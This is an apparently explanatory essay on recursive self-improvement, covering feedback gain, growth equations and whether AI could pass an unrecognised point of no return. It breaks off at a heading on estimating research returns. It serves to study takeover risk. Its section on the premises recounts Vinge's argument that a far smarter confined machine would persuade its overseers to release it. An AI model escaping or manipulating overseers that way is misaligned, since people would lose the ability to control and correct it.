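# Recursive self-improvement as a positive feedback process, and whether it has an unrecognised point of no return

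## The argument and its four premises

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems. This is a positive feedback process, meaning that its output increases its further output. A better model helps researchers build the next one sooner, and the next one helps them more. Positive feedback can die out, grow steadily or run away. Some people fear that this loop will pass a point after which each improvement causes a larger one, and that nobody will notice until it is too late to stop it. The large, rapid rise in AI capability that would follow is usually called an intelligence explosion.

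Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) wrote *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. She described an explosion that starts at a discrete point and marks a "point of no return", meaning that if humanity loses control there, it cannot get it back. She added that "we could easily cross the threshold without realising."

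### What AI research consists of

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts until the model does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. This process is called a training run, and for the largest models it can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Much of the work comes earlier. Researchers think of a change, such as a different arrangement of the network or a cleaner set of training data, then implement it in code and test it on a small model, because testing it on a large one would cost too much. Many ideas fail at this stage, and the rest go into the next large training run. All of this work requires compute, the computing power used to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas.

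A model can help with each of these jobs. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the company's work into engineering (writing code, setting up the machines, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Once, when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

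Research is patchier. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

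Agents do much worse when they have no score to optimise. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a test in which models were given the questions behind the researchers' own unpublished papers and their attempts were graded. The agents could do the engineering but could not recognise that an approach had failed and start again. Anthropic also reports a large remaining gap in AI's judgement about which goals are worth pursuing. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) cites Anthropic's September figures, which have AI leading about 26% of the company's research and development and collaborating on 90%. It adds that AI which builds better versions of itself without human guidance does not yet exist.

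Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, which is a fair question, since the thing that improves is a company's whole research operation. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, answers it by treating the loop as a property of that operation, including its staff, laboratories and computers. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term just as broadly, for everything from people doing almost all the work to people doing none of it. An older, narrower usage, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, covers only improvements that increase the system's capacity to improve. The broad usage suits the argument better because a loop can amplify itself with people still inside it, but the narrow one is a useful reminder that a model can get better at a task, such as writing sonnets, without speeding up further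 improvement.

### From Good to Vinge

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the loop decades before any machine could take much part in it. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He thought it might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

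The famous version came six years later, in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good began by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control," according to the passage reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. An article in Gizmodo pointed out that writers who quote Good tend to drop this condition. The omission is unfortunate because the condition shows that Good did not treat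 control as certain, as he did the explosion.

The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) mentions a conversation with von Neumann about how the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam describes this in one sentence, without reference to a self-improving machine. He is also paraphrasing, so it's hard to be sure that the word was von Neumann's.

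*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) combined the two strands. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Such intelligence would speed up progress, including progress in making still greater intelligence. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but avoided its worst consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also raised the idea of an unrecognised start. He thought the triggering event would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", and imagined them protesting that they were just tweaking some parameters.

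### Three meanings of "singularity"

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine senses of the word "singularity". Three of them matter for this argument, and people often switch between them.

In mathematics a singularity is, roughly, a place where a quantity goes to infinity. A growth formula can do this at a finite date. In *Doomsday*, a 1960 article in the journal *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a formula to about two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is still finite. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the population scientist Joel Cohen on the precise date, which was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday). The forecast allowed an error of five and a half years either way, but population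 growth had already stopped following the formula in the 1970s. Hardly anyone expects AI capability to become infinite either. Sandberg remarks that few if any people find this version plausible, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes it, since they expect the formula to stop fitting before the date arrives. The common objection that nothing real grows to infinity is therefore true, but it doesn't weaken the fear of an intelligence explosion, which doesn't depend on infinite growth.

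The second meaning is a limit to prediction. Vinge called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky, in a 2007 essay first published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, gave the strong form of the reason: only a mind at least as clever as the superhuman one could work out its next step. This claim is about what forecasters can know, and it doesn't imply that people are helpless, since a club player who cannot predict a chess engine's next move can still close the program.

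The third meaning is loss of human control. It is the only one that amounts to a point of no return, a moment after which people can no longer prevent the outcome, whether or not they know it. This meaning is common in the press. For example, Axios' *The singularity is here, again* (2023) describes an "irreversible technological shift" in which AI becomes self-improving and more powerful than humankind. Vinge also used it when he wrote of a runaway "beyond any hope of control". But it has no entry of its own among Sandberg's nine meanings, or among the three schools of thought that Yudkowsky separated in 2007 (accelerating change, the limit to prediction and the intelligence explosion). Sandberg and Yudkowsky sort ideas mainly by how fast things change or how strange they become, rather than by whether anyone can still stop the change.

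### The premises

With the loss of control kept apart from the other two meanings, the argument comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Better AI speeds up the making of better AI.
2. The feedback gain can rise above one.
3. Crossing that threshold leaves no mark that people would recognise at the time.
4. After the crossing, people cannot stop or reverse the process.

Conclusion: a point of no return may pass unrecognised.

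The first premise is now the least controversial. Salvaggio, who doubts the larger story, accepts that models have become much better at coding. Sceptics dispute how far this goes, which the second premise addresses. The feedback gain is how much further improvement one unit of improvement causes on its next pass round the loop. At a gain of one half, an improvement causes a further improvement half its size, then one a quarter its size, and the effect dies away. At a gain above one, each further improvement is larger than the last, and the loop is self-amplifying. In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky gives the same condition, that each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size.

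The threshold is the point at which the gain reaches one. Hastings-Woodhouse meant the point at which AI becomes better than top human engineers at improving AI, and the two need not coincide. In Burtsev's model, crossing the threshold depends on how strongly improvements feed back into research and how quickly further progress gets harder, and it need not happen at any particular level of capability. Mediocre AI in a well-organised laboratory might cross it, while brilliant AI might not if it had to wait for computers to test its ideas.

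The literature gives two different reasons for the third premise. Vinge pictured a sudden event that surprises everyone, including the people who cause it. Burtsev's reason is that amplification close to the threshold is so weak that it looks like ordinary progress. Even if nobody predicted a sudden start, it might be obvious within weeks. A gradual start could stay hidden for a long time, but it would also leave a long time to act.

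Most of the alarm depends on premise 4, which gets the least argument. Good left it open, but Vinge argued for it by asking readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He reckoned that the prisoner would eventually persuade them to do something that let the prisoner out. Even if he is right, his reasoning concerns a machine already far beyond human ability, and the loop might cross the threshold years before any such machine existed. For the conclusion to follow, people must lose the ability to stop the process before they recognise what is happening, and premise 3 covers only the instant of crossing. If months of visible acceleration separate the crossing from the loss of that ability, the point of no return comes at the end of those months, and people may well see it coming.

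### Why amplification and control come apart

Some of the premises depend on others. The second can be true only if the first is, and the third presupposes a crossing. But whether the loop amplifies itself doesn't determine whether people can stop it, or vice versa.

Suppose first that premises 1 to 3 hold and premise 4 fails. The gain at some company rises slowly to 1.05, and each pass round the loop takes six months. An improvement worth one unit then causes 1.05 units of improvement on the next pass and about 1.6 on the tenth, five years later. New hires, new chips and lucky ideas also affect progress, so nobody would notice the moment when the gain passed one. Throughout those years, though, managers approve each training run, an electricity company supplies the power and a government could order a halt. Any of them could stop the loop on the day the gain passed one or a year later. The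 amplification may even end without them, because in Burtsev's model the gain can fall back below one as research gets harder.

People who don't know about a crossing have no reason to act on it and quite possibly won't, but they may still have the power to stop. Some precautions would also work whether or not anyone had measured the gain. Ord's list of possible restrictions includes two of these, speed limits on how much capability may rise per month and enforced pauses at set capability levels. Hastings-Woodhouse herself reports the safety researcher Paul Christiano's view that a slow ramp-up is likelier than a runaway, and notes that a slow ramp-up could give humanity a chance to intervene.

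Now the opposite case. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence grows by the same fixed amount every year. Nothing accelerates. The machines still overtake people eventually, and it might look sudden, because people are bad at telling apart levels of intelligence below their own. Add some ordinary history: hospitals, power grids and armies come to depend on these systems, and no country will switch its own off while its rivals keep theirs. People then cannot stop the process, although the gain never came near one. (Premise 4 speaks of what happens "after the crossing", and here there isn't one, but its substance holds.)

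Vinge's other argument for premise 4 is rivalry, which does not depend on a runaway. He held that every advance in automation gives such a compelling competitive advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Anthropic makes a milder argument along the same lines in its account of what a real pause would take. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped, even though training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. One laboratory could stop on its own, but Anthropic expects that this would mostly change which laboratory leads.

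## When a feedback loop dies out, grows steadily or runs away

When the feedback gain is below one, each pass round the loop adds less than the one before, and the total improvement approaches a limit. For an original improvement of one unit and a gain of g, that limit is 1/(1 − g). With a gain of 0.5, the total reaches 1.875 units after three passes and never exceeds 2. With a gain of 0.9, the additions shrink more slowly and the total approaches 10, so a loop that dies out can still multiply the original improvement almost tenfold.

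At a gain of exactly one, every pass adds one unit, so the total grows steadily and without limit. At a gain of 1.1, each pass adds more than the last. The first three add 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33 units, and the fiftieth adds about 117. Mathematically, this growth has no limit either.

Loops just below and just above the threshold can look much alike for a while. After ten passes, a loop with a gain of 0.99 has reached a total of 10.5, and one with a gain of 1.01 has reached 11.6. But the first loop will level off at 100, while the second passes 100 after about seventy passes and keeps growing.

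A microphone near its own loudspeaker is an everyday example of a feedback loop. The microphone picks up sound from the loudspeaker, the amplifier boosts it, and the loudspeaker plays it again. If each return is half as strong as the one before, a spoken word sounds a little too loud and soon fades. If somebody turns up the volume until each return is stronger than the one before, the sound builds into a howl. The amplifier's maximum power limits how loud the howl can get, and the person at the controls can still turn it down.

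The sums above count passes but leave out how long each pass takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that if the microphone is thirty metres from the loudspeaker, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. At a gain of 1.1, ten passes a second make the sound about 2.6 times stronger every second. If the microphone is moved to three metres away and the volume is turned down a little to keep the gain at 1.1, the sound goes round a hundred times a second. It would then get nearly 14,000 times stronger every second if the amplifier had no power limit. The difference comes entirely from the generation time, which is the time one pass takes.

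### From passes to growth curves

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion smooth the passes into a continuous curve. If A is some measure of AI capability and t is time, then dA/dt is the speed at which capability is rising, and the usual equation is

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k scales the speed of improvement, and the exponent p sets how strongly current capability affects that speed. When p is 0, capability has no effect. When p is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed, and when p is 2, doubling capability quadruples the speed.

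Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before.

| p | Time each doubling takes, compared with the last | Growth | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | linear | no |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | as the square of time | no |
| 1 | the same | exponential | no |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | hyperbolic | yes |
| 2 | half as long | hyperbolic | yes |

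When p is below one, capability rises forever but its percentage growth rate falls. When p is above one, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the total time is finite, just as the total improvement is in the loop with a gain of 0.5. If p is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Growth of this kind is called singular. The formula that put the world's population at infinity in November 2026 had a p of roughly 2.

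The robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that he was surprised to get a singularity merely by setting the exponent p to 2. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he then worked out what happens as p falls towards one. If capability starts at a pace that would multiply it by about 2.7 a year under ordinary exponential growth, the curve reaches infinity after one year with p at 2, ten years with p at 1.1 and a hundred years with p at 1.01. For any p above one, it still reaches infinity in a finite time. After ten years, the curve with p at 1.01 stands at about 38,000 times its starting level and the plain exponential at about 22,000, a small difference after growth on that scale. Any practical limit on AI would probably come into play long before year 100.

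In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) supposed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people produce the knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the long-running regular doubling of computing power. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, the speed goes to infinity at a finite date. He admitted that his assumption was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and he tried weaker ones. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, because each computer gets faster and there are also more of them, computing power again goes to infinity at a finite date. Whether p is above or below one for AI research depends on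 the returns to research, which people have to estimate from data.

### A test for infinite growth

In the equation with p, all super-exponential growth is also singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of that equation. He replaces it with the general form dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule that connects the level of capability with the speed of its rise. At level A, a small further gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the present level, A₀, all the way to infinity gives the time needed to get there:

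time to infinity = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral has a finite value, growth is singular. If it has no limit, capability will eventually pass any level you care to name, but there is no date on which it becomes infinite. (The test also requires f to stay above zero all the way up, or the growth would simply stop.)

The standard example of the second outcome is f(A) = A log A. The integral is then log(log A), which rises very slowly but has no limit, so growth is not singular. It is still super-exponential, with capability following A₀^(e^t). Starting from 10, capability reaches about 520 after one unit of time, about 24 million after two and a 21-digit number after three. Moravec had found the same behaviour with a nearly identical function, and that squaring the logarithm is enough to restore the singularity.

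Ord gives a reason why AI research might follow such a rule. Suppose that A is the number of AI researchers and that each one's productivity rises in proportion to log A, because they learn a little from one another. Their total output is then proportional to A log A. Sandberg recounts that the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the same form for a similar reason. Kurzweil thought the value of a network to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, and he rejected anything faster because it would lead to infinite information, which he found too unlikely. But Ord concedes that the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow. Growth could easily fall outside it if new ideas get even slightly harder to find.

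So far this is a fine point of calculus. It becomes much more important once each pass round the loop takes a definite time.

### Why bigger steps are never enough

Researchers have to train and test a better AI model before it can help them. A smooth equation leaves out this delay, because in it every improvement starts contributing to the next one immediately.

Suppose the speed of improvement equals the square of capability, which starts at 1. If improvement is continuous, capability reaches infinity after one year. If improvement instead happens in yearly passes, each adding the square of the current level, capability is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in the following years. This growth is very fast, but capability cannot reach infinity by any given date, because the loop will have run a finite number of times and each pass will have added a finite amount. The same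 reasoning applies if a different rule makes the steps larger.

For growth to reach infinity in a finite time, the passes of a loop have to get shorter. Ord proves that when a loop proceeds in passes, growth is singular in this sense if and only if the durations of all the passes add up to a finite time and the improvements add up to infinity. He calls the requirement on the durations the Zeno condition. Passes of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on satisfy it, because they add up to two years. Passes of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but they fail the condition because they shrink too slowly for their total duration to have a limit.

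Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme loops.

Whether growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time, is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In one loop, the nth pass takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in about 25 months. This growth is not singular, because the passes shrink too slowly. In a second loop, the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is slightly less, and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular and reaches infinity after a little more than a hundred years, but by the end of year 99 A has risen by only about 415 units. Someone who wanted to keep control of a machine would much rather face the second loop, which would look like slow progress for most of a century, than the first, which would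 hit every physical limit in just over two years.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. A loop that doubles capability in each one-second pass has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in each two-second pass. In the yearly example above, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at one year. Rapidly falling doubling times show that growth is super-exponential, but they don't show that the passes are getting shorter. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a 2026 survey of recursive self-improvement, makes the same distinction, noting that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next.

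Burtsev derives a related limit differently. In his model, an improvement is multiplied by less than the gain in each development cycle, however much a laboratory raises its research output by hiring people or buying chips. With a gain of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the improvement grows by a factor of less than 1.44 a year. Faster amplification requires a higher gain or a shorter cycle.

### Solomonoff's doublings

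The simplest example of a shrinking generation time goes back to Ray Solomonoff, one of the researchers who founded the mathematical theory of machine learning. In Ord's simplified version, AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and they run on those computers. Each doubling of computer speed therefore doubles the speed of the researchers and halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third half a year, and so on:

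2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

After four years, computer speed is infinite.

When Solomonoff (1985) wrote *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that the rate of this decline was proportional to the size of the computer science community, counting machines as members. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. He also let the machine part of the community grow with the money spent on it. If the yearly budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, his equation reached infinity in 4.62 years. A tenth of that budget gave 11.11 years and a hundredth gave 21.51. The wait was less than five times as long with a hundredth of the spending because the machines' own contribution soon mattered more than the budget.

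He didn't take the result literally, writing that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. For the case with a tenth of the budget, he wrote that "Infinity is a bit high", but he thought a growth factor of at least 100 was very likely over those eleven years. To illustrate this, he asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

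Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to build and test a new machine. The first three doublings still take 2 years, 1 year and 6 months, but every later one takes 3 months. At the end of year four, when the original series reaches infinity, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on speed doubles four times a year, so it grows exponentially by a factor of 16 each year. If the minimum were six months, the yearly factor would be 4, and if it were one month, the factor would be 4,096.

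The floor removes the singularity completely, yet at 16 times a year, computer speed would rise about a millionfold in the next five years.

### How short a pass could get

For today's AI, the slowest part of a pass through the feedback loop may be the training run. In March 2025 it took about three months to train a leading model, and companies released new ones every one to two years. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that these delays would slow acceleration but not prevent it, because a company can use some gains in efficiency to shorten training instead of making a cleverer model. If its training methods become twice as efficient, it can train an equally clever model in half the time.

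His central guess is that AI software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled. If one more doubling is needed to shorten training runs, the total rises to six and the acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay is greater if AI takes over the research suddenly, while training runs are still long. A simple simulation starts with a 100-day training run and software improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. In this simulation, capability goes to infinity in about 5 months if the company can apply improvements without retraining, and in about 16 months if it can't.

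Davidson calls this a rough research note, and the infinities depend on training runs getting shorter without end, which neither he nor Ord expects to happen in reality. The loops in AI research have very different lengths. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, designing a better way to train models takes months, and rewriting the software that gives a model its tools and instructions can take seconds. The fastest loop won't necessarily set the pace. Ord expects the very fast ones to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because each affects only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. For example, an agent that keeps rewriting its own instructions doesn't change the underlying model.

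Human population growth has such a floor because people can reproduce only so fast. Sandberg mentions a later version of the population formula that allows for this limit. This version has no singularity, and the turning point of population growth comes around the year 2000.

### The phases of an explosion, and its end

Ord describes what he considers a plausible course for an intelligence explosion, assuming that generation time has a minimum and capability has a limit. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI does more of the work, each generation takes less time and the growth rate rises, making growth super-exponential. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches its limit.

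Suppose that every pass makes AI 1.5 times as capable. If a pass takes a year at first, AI becomes 1.5 times as capable each year. If passes shrink to one month and stay there, it becomes about 130 times as capable each year. All of the acceleration comes from shorter passes, because the proportional gain per pass stays the same. If each pass added a fixed amount instead, growth would only be linear once passes stopped getting shorter. Ord thinks fixed proportional gains are quite plausible but does not claim to have shown that they would occur.

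The levelling off at the end usually follows the logistic equation, which subtracts a braking term from exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling. If K is a million, the braking term removes a thousandth of the growth at a capability of 1,000 and half of it at 500,000. The early part of an S-shaped curve therefore looks just like an exponential, and nobody can find the ceiling from that part alone.

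Self-improvement could hit a ceiling at several levels. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and it could not predict a chaotic system far ahead or win a hopeless position in a game. Well below that level, silicon chips may reach the limit of their design, or neural networks may turn out to be a poor way of using the available computing power. Training data may also lack skills that people never put into words, or some weakness in the AI that started the process might stall it. Ord complains that people often tacitly assume an explosion will stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then reason about the resulting AI as if it were omniscient or perfectly rational. An explosion that stalled early could produce a far less capable AI.

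The usual economic models don't help much in judging where the ceiling is. They represent diminishing returns by a power of A, so progress keeps getting harder at the same proportional rate but never stops for that reason alone. Ord regards this as a byproduct of a convenient formula, and the absence of a ceiling in these models is not evidence that there isn't one.

Ceilings can also move. In Burtsev's model the limit applies to one approach to research, and a major scientific advance could raise it. Sandberg describes a model of cities in which something similar happens repeatedly. Larger cities produce more innovation per person, so growth is super-exponential until resources run short, and then the city must innovate to avoid collapse. Each innovation allows another burst of growth, but the time between necessary innovations keeps getting shorter. A chain of AI breakthroughs might similarly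 sustain an explosion for some time. Eventually it would need breakthroughs faster than people or AIs could test them, so the floor on generation time would matter here too.

A ceiling on growth is more reassuring the lower it is. If growth ends at twice the present level of capability, there may be little to fear from the explosion, but a ceiling at a million times the present level would not protect people while capability was rising towards it.

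### How the choice of measure can create an infinity

All of these curves describe a quantity A, but it is unclear what A should be because there is no agreed measure of intelligence. Even if people agreed on how to rank every AI system, they would still have to decide what numbers to attach to the ranks. For example, the Elo ratings of chess programs, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. But a fixed gain in Elo multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor, so measured by those odds, the programs have improved exponentially. Ord doubts that either description is right.

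The feedback gain also depends on the unit of improvement. If successive versions of an AI score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some scale, the improvements are 1, 2 and 4, each twice the last, and the gain appears to be two. If we count doublings instead, the same versions score 0, 1, 2 and 3, so every improvement is 1 and the gain is one. We therefore have to choose a unit before we can say that a loop has crossed the threshold. Burtsev uses the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. On his scale, if the human contribution stays constant and we ignore the delay, a gain above one is the same condition as p above one for cost efficiency. A loop could therefore be self-amplifying in raw scores but grow only steadily on Burtsev's scale.

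Singular growth is less sensitive to this choice, because when a quantity goes to infinity its logarithm does too. But some changes of measure do remove the infinity. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system works on average before it makes a mistake. If an AI makes 10 mistakes per 1,000 tasks in one year, and 8, 6, 4, 2 and then 0 in the following years, the average number of tasks between mistakes rises from 100 to 125, 167, 250 and 500, and then to infinity. This looks like an explosion on a graph, but the share of tasks done correctly rises by only 0.2 percentage points a year, from 99% to 100%.

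Physicists once had a similar problem with black holes. The equations that Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916 had a singularity at the edge of the black hole, and it took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. (The singularity at the centre did not go away.)

This matters for a widely used measure of AI progress, the time horizon developed by the research organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the computer tasks it can complete, judged by how long they take people. Time horizons have grown exponentially, perhaps faster. But Ord notes that they behave somewhat like the time between failures, so an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on that kind of task. The AI might still be unable to learn on the job or come up with an original idea. He also doubts that growth in such measures would shorten the passes of the loop towards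 zero, since an infinite horizon is a duration, not a speed.

Efficiency, which many economic models use as A, has a related weakness. An AI with unlimited effective computing power could solve many problems, but perhaps not those where no program can check the answer, because much recent training relies on such checks. Some agents do badly at research when they have no score to optimise, which suggests that this concern is real. AI might therefore still be worse than people at some of the work even after a singularity in efficiency.

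### A decade of progress every year

Ord ends his paper by warning against taking reassurance from the demanding conditions for singular growth, or from the many ways the infinities in the models could fail to occur. If AI made research ten times faster but the growth curve otherwise kept the shape it would have had with human researchers alone, there would be no singularity and no change in the type of growth. People would still get a decade's worth of progress every year, and with it many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

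A loop with a gain below one can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose that human researchers contribute one unit of improvement during every pass, and that the gain is 0.9. Each contribution eventually produces ten units in total, so progress rises from one unit per pass to about nine after twenty passes, and eventually to nearly ten. Someone checking only for a gain above one would correctly report that the loop was not self-amplifying, despite this speedup.

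Such a speed-up is dangerous because the rest of society might not speed up with it. Ord expects AI capabilities to advance faster relative to safety research, deliberation inside the companies and society's ability to understand what is happening. Bigger jumps between releases would also give people fewer chances to learn from the failures of moderately powerful systems. A company three months ahead of its rival would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and a legislature that took two years to pass a law about AI would be twenty years behind by the same measure.

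## Whether improvements make the next improvement easier to find

Research usually gets harder over time because people make the easy discoveries first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions two that AI researchers have already used up: deleting duplicate text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. The feedback loop can still accelerate if each improvement adds research labour faster than the next improvement gets harder to find.

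Progress in AI software can slow down even while the AI workforce keeps doubling, if the research needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose that one AI can do everything a human researcher does and writes one paper a month, and that two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half months.

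If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many of them take eight months in total. In both cases, each improvement is harder to find than the last. The dividing line between them is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, so that every doubling takes two months.

### Jones's equation

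Economists describe this contest between labour and difficulty with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

In Jones's work, A was the level of technology, but in most recent work on AI it is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work the software does with a given amount of computing. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

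The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. But two teams often try the same idea, and large groups are hard to coordinate, so λ is probably lower. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the speed of progress by only about 52%.

The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The percentage growth rate is δ L^λ A^(−β), so if the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 29% when β is 0.5 and by about 41% when β is 0.75. For any β above zero, a fixed number of human researchers will therefore produce slower and slower percentage growth. In Jones's account of the economy, technology kept growing exponentially because the population did.

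AI research has another possible source of labour. If AI can do all of the research, the amount of labour is the compute available to run it, C, multiplied by its efficiency:

L = C × A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With C held fixed, this is the equation dA/dt = kA^p from the previous section, and p is 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when p is above one, which means when λ is larger than β, or when

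r = λ/β

is above one. (Holding compute fixed leaves open whether research labour can stand in for compute, a separate condition that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examine in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).)

The ratio r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Integrating Jones's equation over time shows that A^β grows in proportion to all the research done so far, after a deduction for duplicated effort. When the workforce is growing steadily, doubling the cumulative input multiplies that total by 2^λ and therefore multiplies A by 2^(λ/β), which is r doublings.

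### Why a value above one need not mean a sudden jump

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which raises the growth rate by 52%, and makes ideas harder to find, which lowers it by 29%. The growth rate is then about 7% higher, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% more time than the last.

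If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take about 7.5 years in the first case and 16.7 years in the second. The first loop is self-amplifying and in theory reaches infinity after about fifteen years. But someone watching it would see the doubling time fall gradually, from twelve months to six over the first seven and a half years.

The ratio r determines whether successive doublings get shorter or longer, but how fast they do so also depends on λ. If r is still 1.2 but no effort is duplicated, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and ten doublings take about 6.3 years.

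The starting speed can matter more than either. Forethought expects a large burst of extra labour when AI first becomes able to do all the research, because a company with enough computers to train a leading model can use them to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. As a rough guess, this might cut the doubling time of AI software from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes only 63% as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days. Both calculations assume no duplicated effort.

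### How people estimate r

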